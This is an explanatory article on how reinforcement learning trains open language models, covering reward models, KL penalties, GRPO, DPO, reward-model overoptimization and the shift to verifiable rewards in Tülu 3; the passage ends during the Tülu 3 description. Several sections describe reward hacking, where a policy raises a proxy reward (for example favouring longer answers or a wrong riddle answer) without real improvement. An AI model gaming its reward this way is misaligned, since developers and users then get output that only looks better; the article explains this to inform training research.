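# How reward models stopped being the main target of reinforcement learning in open language models, and what replaced them

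## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn a language model, a network that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. From 2022 the score usually came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to give each answer a single number. In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, most of the reinforcement learning instead takes its score from programs that check answers, language models that grade answers against written criteria, or the output probabilities of specialist teacher models.

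In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert, who has worked on several open models, describes a major change in training about once a year. Through 2023, developers generally followed the three-stage recipe of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. They added checked rewards in 2024, made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the recipe in 2025, and by 2026 were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

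### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

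Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful and well behaved. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same prediction loss to example conversations. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model is trained to write the answers and not the user's messages. SFT is simple and stable, but it can only train the model to imitate the text supplied, and it provides no signal that an answer is bad.

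Reinforcement learning supplies that signal, and it does so on the model's own answers. The model in training is now called the policy. For each prompt the policy samples an answer token by token; one complete answer, or one complete attempt at a task with tools, is a rollout. Something outside the policy gives the rollout a reward, which is a number. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters according to

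change in parameters ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better y scored than whatever the algorithm compares it with. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

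That formula does not depend on where the score came from. In *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that training on learned preferences and training on checked answers use the same algorithms. A developer can therefore replace the source of the reward and keep most of the training code, which helps explain how the field changed targets so quickly.

### The objective

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard objective has two terms:

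maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over the dataset's prompts and the policy's sampled answers. On its own, it would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd. The second term, weighted by the coefficient β, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that were improbable under the reference.

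The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

To see the effect of β, suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 10, it does so about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% before training, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the time. The formula also shows that an answer with almost no probability under the reference becomes common only if its reward is very large or β is very small.

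The penalty is there because a reward model is a proxy, learned from a limited set of comparisons. A policy that drifts far from the answers in that set can produce text that scores well but reads badly. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, and sometimes making it worse. When developers moved to rewards from programs that check answers, the danger seemed smaller, and many removed the penalty by setting β to zero to let the policy explore. Lambert reports in the same lecture that this became usual for mathematics problems answered in a single turn, but that the penalty is coming back in long tool-using tasks, where developers want it for stability.

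### How a reward model learns from pairs

Training starts with preference data, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives a typical example with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The first names Rayleigh scattering and identifies which wavelengths scatter more, while the second is a vague description of light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A human or AI annotator picks the first.

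To turn such picks into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the labels reflect these strengths with some noise. If the reward model gives the chosen answer the score r(c) and the rejected answer the score r(r), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen one is

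P(c preferred to r) = exp(r(c)) / (exp(r(c)) + exp(r(r))) = σ(r(c) − r(r))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(c) − r(r))

averaged over the dataset. Take scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the first answer wins 73% of such comparisons. If the annotator did pick the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked the second, the difference changes sign, the predicted probability is 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. The correction is larger in the second case too, so pairs that the reward model already orders correctly, by a wide margin, hardly affect it any more.

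The reward model is usually a language model with one added layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. Developers commonly train it on the preference data only once, because it tends to overfit on a second pass.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a reward model has no natural zero and no value that means "correct". It can rank two wrong proofs without indicating that both are wrong. The size of the gap also reflects how much annotators disagree. A one-point gap corresponds to roughly a quarter of the labels favoring the lower-scoring answer, but reinforcement learning then pursues the higher score regardless of that disagreement. Because the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single strength, it cannot represent annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert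 calls it a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems fair because it has lasted mainly by working in practice.

The same pairs can also train the policy directly, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by applying a similar classification-style loss to the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. It learns from preferences, but it is not reinforcement learning in the sense used here because it does not sample answers from the policy during training.

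### Comparing rollouts within a group

The advantage needs something to compare a rollout with. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a further network, often another copy of the language model, to predict the reward to be expected at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer competes with the others:

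advantage of rollout i = (reward i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a program that marks answers right or wrong gives four rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token in the two right answers more likely, including any mistakes, and every token in the two wrong answers less likely, including any sound steps. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it means. This example divides by four; the sample standard deviation, which divides by three, would give advantages of ±0.87.) GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, using a method from PPO.

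If all four rollouts earn 1, the mean is also 1 and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all four earn 0. The penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference if β is above zero, but the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This happens often with right-or-wrong rewards. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets four correct answers in 81% of groups, and the computing time spent on those groups is wasted. Larger groups help (*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question), and so does choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Many developers sample perhaps 16 answers to each problem before training and keep the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, drops groups with identical rewards during training and refills the batch.

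If one rollout in four succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful one an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this step because the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. But he notes that a hard question with a single success may deserve the extra weight.

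Reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare, but the division in the same formula magnifies small gaps. Scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 produce advantages of 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be noise, changes the policy more than the difference between right and wrong did in the first example.

### Where the reward comes from

Four kinds of source appear in the recipes from 2022 to 2026:

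- A reward model gives the whole answer one score that it learned from preference pairs.
- A checker, which is a program, compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code; training on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).
- A judge model, a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade, reads the answer and scores it against criteria, often a written list known as a rubric.
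- A teacher model scores each token by the probability that it would itself have given that token, a method called on-policy distillation when the student produces the text.

Lambert's teaching examples show the difference between the first two sources. A request to add up the primes below 20 has one right answer, 77, which a program can check for. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single right answer, so its score must weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. A teacher gives more detailed feedback than the other sources because it scores every token, whereas a checker gives one number for a rollout of several thousand tokens. The student still samples its own answers and receives scores for them, so this kind of distillation fits the training loop described above, although some would rather call it imitation.

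Lambert warns that the clean line between preference rewards and checked rewards is a teaching device, and that real recipes usually mix the two. A recipe can still be described by its primary target, the source that accounts for most of its reinforcement learning. Three quantities measure this: the source's share of the reinforcement learning steps, its share of the prompts, and its weight in the total reward.

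A reward model's share of training can differ a good deal depending on how it is measured. For example, a developer might train for 900 steps on mathematics problems with a checker, then for 100 steps of the same size in which a reward model scores half the prompts and the checker scores the other half. The reward model would take part in 10% of all steps and score 5% of all prompts. But it would score half the prompts in the final phase, which may shape much of what users notice.

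Weight is the hardest of the three measures to interpret. Suppose the total reward is the checker's result, which is 1 for a pass, plus one tenth of the reward model's score. If four rollouts all pass and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 2, their totals are 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. GRPO subtracts the mean of 1.15, divides by the standard deviation of 0.05, and returns +1, −1, −1 and +1. The reward model determines the entire update despite having a tenth of the checker's weight, because the checker's reward is the same for every rollout and cancels out when the mean is subtracted. A published weight shows what the developer intended, but a component's actual influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. A source is clearly primary when the three measures agree, but the label needs an explanation when they don't.

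### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom work out these shares. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and sometimes with intermediate versions from each stage. Of the 26 entries in Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports from 2025, weights were released for 24, and all or most of the data for only 10. With the weights, a researcher can test how the finished model behaves, but cannot recover which reward produced the behaviour or how many steps each phase took. Olmo 3 is among the few models whose training stages others can inspect and partly repeat.

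For most other models, the evidence is the developer's own technical report. These reports detail the methods the developer wants to present and cover the rest unevenly. Lambert cautions that a team may have used a technique without mentioning it, so a report that describes a checker at length but never mentions a reward model is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use one. A stated number of steps or prompts is much stronger evidence of how the model was trained. The comparisons in these reports are also mostly by the developers who chose the training recipe, on their own models, and few outside groups have the computing power to repeat them at full size.

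## 2022–2024: The reward model as the target of training, then as a filter for data

Most developers through 2023 followed a three-stage recipe from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the pretrained model GPT-3 further to produce InstructGPT, in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). They hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers.

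Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models in OpenAI's web interface. Requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming made up 57% of the prompts, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. One typical request was for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. No program can mark that story right or wrong, so learning a score from human judgments made sense.

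### InstructGPT's three stages

The contractors first wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained on it for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings and reward-model scores kept rising. Already at this stage, OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which fine-tuned version to keep.

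For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data because the same answer appeared in several closely related pairs. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging the Bradley–Terry loss over them.

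The reward model had 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy. A 175-billion-parameter version was less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. To test how well reward models generalise, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor could.

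InstructGPT's last training stage was reinforcement learning, using PPO and a KL penalty with β = 0.02. The run covered 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 customer prompts, in 500 batches of 512. The reward model scored every rollout, and there was no other reward apart from the KL penalty, so the reward model was the primary target of training.

This training made the policy worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing in next-token prediction on pretraining text, which had little effect on the contractors' preference for the policy's answers.

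In the final evaluation, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. A comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning better indicates the reward model's effect, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, where answers should use only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, against 41% of GPT-3's.

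The people judging these answers were the same kind of contractors who had labelled the training data. Contractors who had produced no training data gave similar preferences, which is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI had recruited them through the same vendors.

### Llama 2's two reward models

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It left the conflict between these aims to later work. To address this conflict, Meta trained two reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety.

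Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, the model's were often just as good, so it moved the annotation effort to comparisons and gathered about 1.4 million of them. An annotator wrote a prompt, picked the better of two answers from different versions of the model, and said how clear the choice was on a four-point scale. Meta built this last judgment into the loss as a margin m:

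L = −log σ(r(c) − r(r) − m)

The margin is larger when the preference is clearer. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin would push the two scores further apart.

The reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how different the answers were. On Meta's safety test set, the safety model picked the annotators' choice 94% of the time when they had called it significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Its overall accuracy was 64.5%, and the helpfulness model's was 63.2% on its own test set. Reinforcement learning compares answers from a single policy, which are often close in quality, so the reward model is often used on comparisons where its accuracy is little better than chance.

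During PPO, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, which is presumably why Meta also tagged prompts.

Meta trained five successive versions, and PPO came late. Until the fourth version it used only rejection sampling: the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the winners. In terms of the general update rule, the best answer gets an advantage of 1 and all the others get 0. The losing answers have no direct effect, however bad they are. PPO also updates the policy between one batch of answers and the next, whereas rejection sampling collects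 a whole dataset from a fixed policy first. (The difference shrinks if the rounds are frequent, as Meta notes.)

Meta then ran PPO starting from the rejection-sampled model, for 200 to 400 iterations with 512 prompts each. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run lasted 18 to 37 hours. Only this model generated samples for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on its highest-scoring answers.

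The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, so Meta added the best samples from all the earlier rounds back to the training data. The reward models also needed new comparisons every week, because they became less accurate as the policy's answers changed.

Human raters then compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2 won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and agreement among raters was at the low end of its range for comparisons this close. Still, an open-weight model had roughly matched ChatGPT at conversation using reward models throughout, and much of the work had gone into choosing fine-tuning data.

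### How far a policy can climb a reward model

A reward model's scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Measuring when this happens would take far too many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

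They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any further training. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers to choose from, the proxy gave 0.90 to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are erratic (with 30,000 answers the winner was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55), but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

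best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants a and b (α and β in the original) are fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how much a small amount of optimisation helps, and b describes how quickly the benefit declines.

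To find where the gold score peaks, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, and substituting this back gives a height of a²/4b. (Gao and colleagues label a chart of maximum scores with a/2b, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

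d* = e^(a/b − 1)

and its height is b·d*.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a run lasts s times as long as the best one, the formula therefore predicts a fraction s(1 − log s) of the best gain, whatever a and b are. A run of half the best length gets 85% of the gain, and a run of twice the best length gets 61%. At about 2.7 times the best length the gain falls to zero, and beyond that the formula predicts worse answers than the model gave before reinforcement learning.

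The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer watching the training reward would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where the extra length helps.

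The gold score peaks later with a larger reward model. In the reinforcement learning fits, b fell as the reward model grew, while a barely changed. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 7.4 with a gain of 1.5. Lowering b to 0.15 moves the peak to d = 20 and doubles the gain to 3.0. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000, and training four times on the same pairs did not match collecting four times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data. It also cites later work in which ensembles of reward models and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization.

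In these experiments, the KL penalty in the standard objective stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. OpenAI and Meta both used the penalty in practice, and Meta found it useful for stability and for limiting reward hacking.

A more promising remedy is to retrain the reward model along the way. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal parts and collects new labels before each one, the predicted gain becomes

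R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

which adds b·d·log k to the gain. The peak also moves k times further out and becomes k times as high. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Meta's weekly labelling followed much the same logic. It checked its reward models against a more general one, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence, which it tentatively put down to the repeated updates. But each round needs more human labels, so the cost of a longer run keeps growing.

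The curves come from one artificial setup, with a gold model whose preferences were perfectly consistent. Real annotators disagree, and sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right. The experiment could not measure this additional error, so it probably understates the problem. The fitted formula for reinforcement learning also breaks down close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and it still fit the results for up to 60,000.

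### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

Even a short PPO run requires the developer to train a reward model, then keep it, the policy, the reference model and the value network running while the policy generates answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids most of this work by training the policy directly on the preference pairs.

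The derivation starts from the best policy under the usual objective, this time with the normalising factor written out:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

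So any reward can be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, except for the Z(x) term. And that term turns out not to matter, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy π in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − β · log(π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)))

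Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. This is still the loss for fitting a reward model to labelled pairs, but the reward is now computed from the policy's own probabilities, so fitting the reward trains the policy.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Predicting the annotator's choice with 73% confidence requires a difference of 1 inside σ. If β is 0.1, the chosen answer must then become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a chosen answer of 200 tokens needs an average increase of only about 5% per token if the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

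As with a reward model, training gives the most weight to pairs of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting essential because the model could degenerate without it.

In Rafailov and colleagues' main test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. In a separate comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters. In the dialogue test, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers instead. These results show that DPO works, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO run.

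DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods. These methods have no separate reward model to overoptimise, so the paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove its errors, because they come from the limited preference data.

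### Why open teams took it up

DPO appealed to teams without OpenAI's budget. Training is much like supervised fine-tuning and needs a fixed set of answer pairs, the policy and a frozen reference model. It doesn't need a value network, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, which is usually the slow part. Teams could also avoid hiring annotators by reusing public preference datasets, including some labelled by language models.

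*Zephyr* (2023) was an early open chat model of this type, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Its report includes the model's answers to a request to "roast me" after each stage. After fine-tuning, the model mocks the user's taste in music, cooking and stories about the cat. After DPO, it offers constructive criticism on creativity and communication skills. This is only one prompt, and not everyone would call the change an improvement, but it shows how preference training can change the manner in which a model answers the same request.

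The Allen Institute for AI used DPO to train Tülu 2, a family of models built from Llama 2 and released with their weights and data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest model as state of the art, presumably among open models, on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two widely used comparisons of chat models. Tülu 2 made it harder to dismiss DPO as a method only for small experiments.

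### Llama 3: the reward model chooses the training data

Meta could afford PPO and had already used it, so its next recipe is better evidence that cost wasn't the only consideration. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a loop in which the reward model no longer trains the policy directly:

1. Annotators compare answers from the best models of the previous round, and Meta trains a reward model on the comparisons.
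2. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects the best.
3. Meta fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, along with other data.
4. DPO then trains it on preference pairs, mostly from the latest batches.

The reward model filters answers in step 2 and has no part in step 4, which limits the harm its mistakes can do. In PPO, if a flaw in the reward model gives bad answers high scores, every update can push the policy further towards them. Here the policy writes a set of answers and the reward model picks from it once per round. Selection can still favour bad answers, as it did with the tornado in the riddle, but the policy can't keep adjusting to the same flaw between rounds.

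Using recent pairs in step 4 addresses a weakness of DPO. DPO never samples from the policy, so old pairs may contain answers the current model would no longer write, and comparing those answers teaches it little about its present mistakes. New comparisons in each round bring the data closer to what the policy produces.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for its large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Meta did have to adjust DPO, excluding formatting tokens from the loss and taking steps to keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops further.

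### A controlled comparison with PPO

PPO did slightly better than DPO in the most careful comparison from this period, despite DPO's popularity and Meta's favorable experience with it. Ivison and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with each algorithm on the same preference data. They used five datasets, with at most 60,908 examples from each, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

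| Preference data | Who judged the answers | After DPO | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | website users, by votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | language models, aspect by aspect | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO cut it to 79.4. Most of the loss in truthfulness comes from another, Nectar. The coding gain is more consistent, since PPO did better in coding on all five datasets.

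The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, switching from StackExchange to UltraFeedback added 4.3 points. Within UltraFeedback, averaging the scores for each aspect of an answer instead of using one overall score added 0.7 points, as much as the average gain from PPO. A small team could reasonably work on better data instead of PPO.

Better reward models did not help PPO much either. Ivison and colleagues trained one on a broader mix of data, which raised its score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained against it did slightly worse overall, at 61.6 instead of 62.2. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average only to 62.8, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where a program could have checked the answers, rose from 53% to 58%.

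The larger reward model was much more useful as a filter. Using it only to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model improved on that model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. These gains start from a different baseline than the PPO averages, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the results are consistent with how Meta had come to use its reward model.

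It is unclear why Meta found DPO better and Ivison and colleagues found PPO better. Meta's models were larger, it collected fresh preference pairs every round, and it emphasized instruction following, where Ivison and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. PPO also has many more settings to get wrong than DPO. The gap is small enough that such details could decide it, so these two results are not enough to name a winner.

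### Before the checkers arrived

By mid-2024, many open models were trained without reinforcement learning, so they had no stage in which a reward model could be the target. Zephyr and Tülu 2 went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and Llama 3 used a reward model only to select data. Preferences still shaped all three, through DPO's preference pairs and the answers the reward model selected. When the Allen Institute introduced checked rewards with Tülu 3 later that year, it followed DPO with a reinforcement learning stage, which Tülu 2 had lacked. In this branch of open models, checkers therefore brought reinforcement learning back rather than replacing a reward model.

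## 2024: Programs that check answers enter the reward

A program can mark any mathematics problem whose answer is known, so mathematics was an obvious place to do without a reward model. Early in 2024, however, DeepSeek still used such a program's marks to train a reward model, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

### DeepSeekMath: a reward model trained on a checker's verdicts

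In *DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 report that introduced GRPO, a rule marked sampled answers right or wrong, and the team trained a reward model on data derived from these marks. The reward model then scored the policy's rollouts. It had the architecture of an ordinary reward model but learned to predict correctness instead of human preference.

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained it on about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks, from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH and from 73.2% to 79.6% on MGSM-zh, although the reinforcement learning used only English questions.

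One reason DeepSeek gives in its report for training a reward model, even when a program can check answers, is that a reward model gives graded scores. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek compared GRPO with an online form of rejection sampling, which used a rule-based checker to reinforce every right answer equally and ignored the wrong ones. GRPO did better, and the team credited its ability to reinforce and penalise answers by different amounts. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, and it would do so even with the checker's ones and zeros. The comparison didn't include GRPO with the checker alone, so it can't show whether the reward model added anything.

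A reward model can also score each step of a solution. In this version of GRPO, DeepSeek normalised the step scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a three-step solution has normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −1 and those in the third −1.5. The update therefore most strongly discourages the step where the solution went wrong. Step scores worked better than a single score at the end, but a program that checks only the final answer can't produce them.

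The team also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of the older data. Two rounds of retraining improved accuracy, and most of the gain came in the first. Meta had retrained Llama 2's reward models for a similar reason.

In an early test of what this kind of training changes, described in the report, DeepSeek sampled K answers to each question before and after reinforcement learning. It measured how often the most common answer was right (Maj@K) and how often at least one answer was right (Pass@K). Only Maj@K improved. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer in three attempts out of ten and the same wrong answer in four. If training raises the right answer to six attempts, it becomes the most common answer, but Pass@10 doesn't change because at least one attempt was already right. DeepSeek concluded that the training had made right answers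 more frequent without adding fundamental ability. It suspected that its choice of questions, all from the fine-tuning data, and its simple sampling method partly explained this result.

DeepSeek suggested three ways to improve rewards: reward models that generalise further, reward models that express uncertainty, and better scoring of individual steps. It did not yet propose dropping the reward model.

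### Tülu 3: the checker's verdict becomes the reward

In Tülu 3, released in November 2024, the Allen Institute replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 940,000 examples. The second was DPO, which used about 270,000 preference pairs for the smaller model, many of them labelled by GPT-4o. The third was reinforcement learning with the program's verdict as the reward, which the team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

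Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says the project coined the term but did not invent the idea. He notes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. The harder part with language models was doing this while preserving their general abilities.

The reward rule was

r(x, y) = 10 if the checker passes answer y, and 0 otherwise

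with the usual KL penalty subtracted. The constant sets the value of a pass relative to the penalty. If β is 0.1, for example, a pass pays for a divergence of 100. (The team used PPO. In GRPO, multiplying every reward by ten would leave the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor.)

The prompts came from three sources, each with its own kind of checker:

| Prompts | Number | What the checker does |
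| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K training problems | 7,473 | Compares the last number in the answer with the known result |
| MATH training problems | 7,500 | Extracts the final answer and compares it, allowing for different formats |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 14,973 | Runs a function written for that type of constraint |

The third set, which made up half of the total, combined ordinary instructions with requirements of the kind used in IFEval, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or an answer without capital letters. A short program can test each of these requirements, even when the instruction is open-ended.

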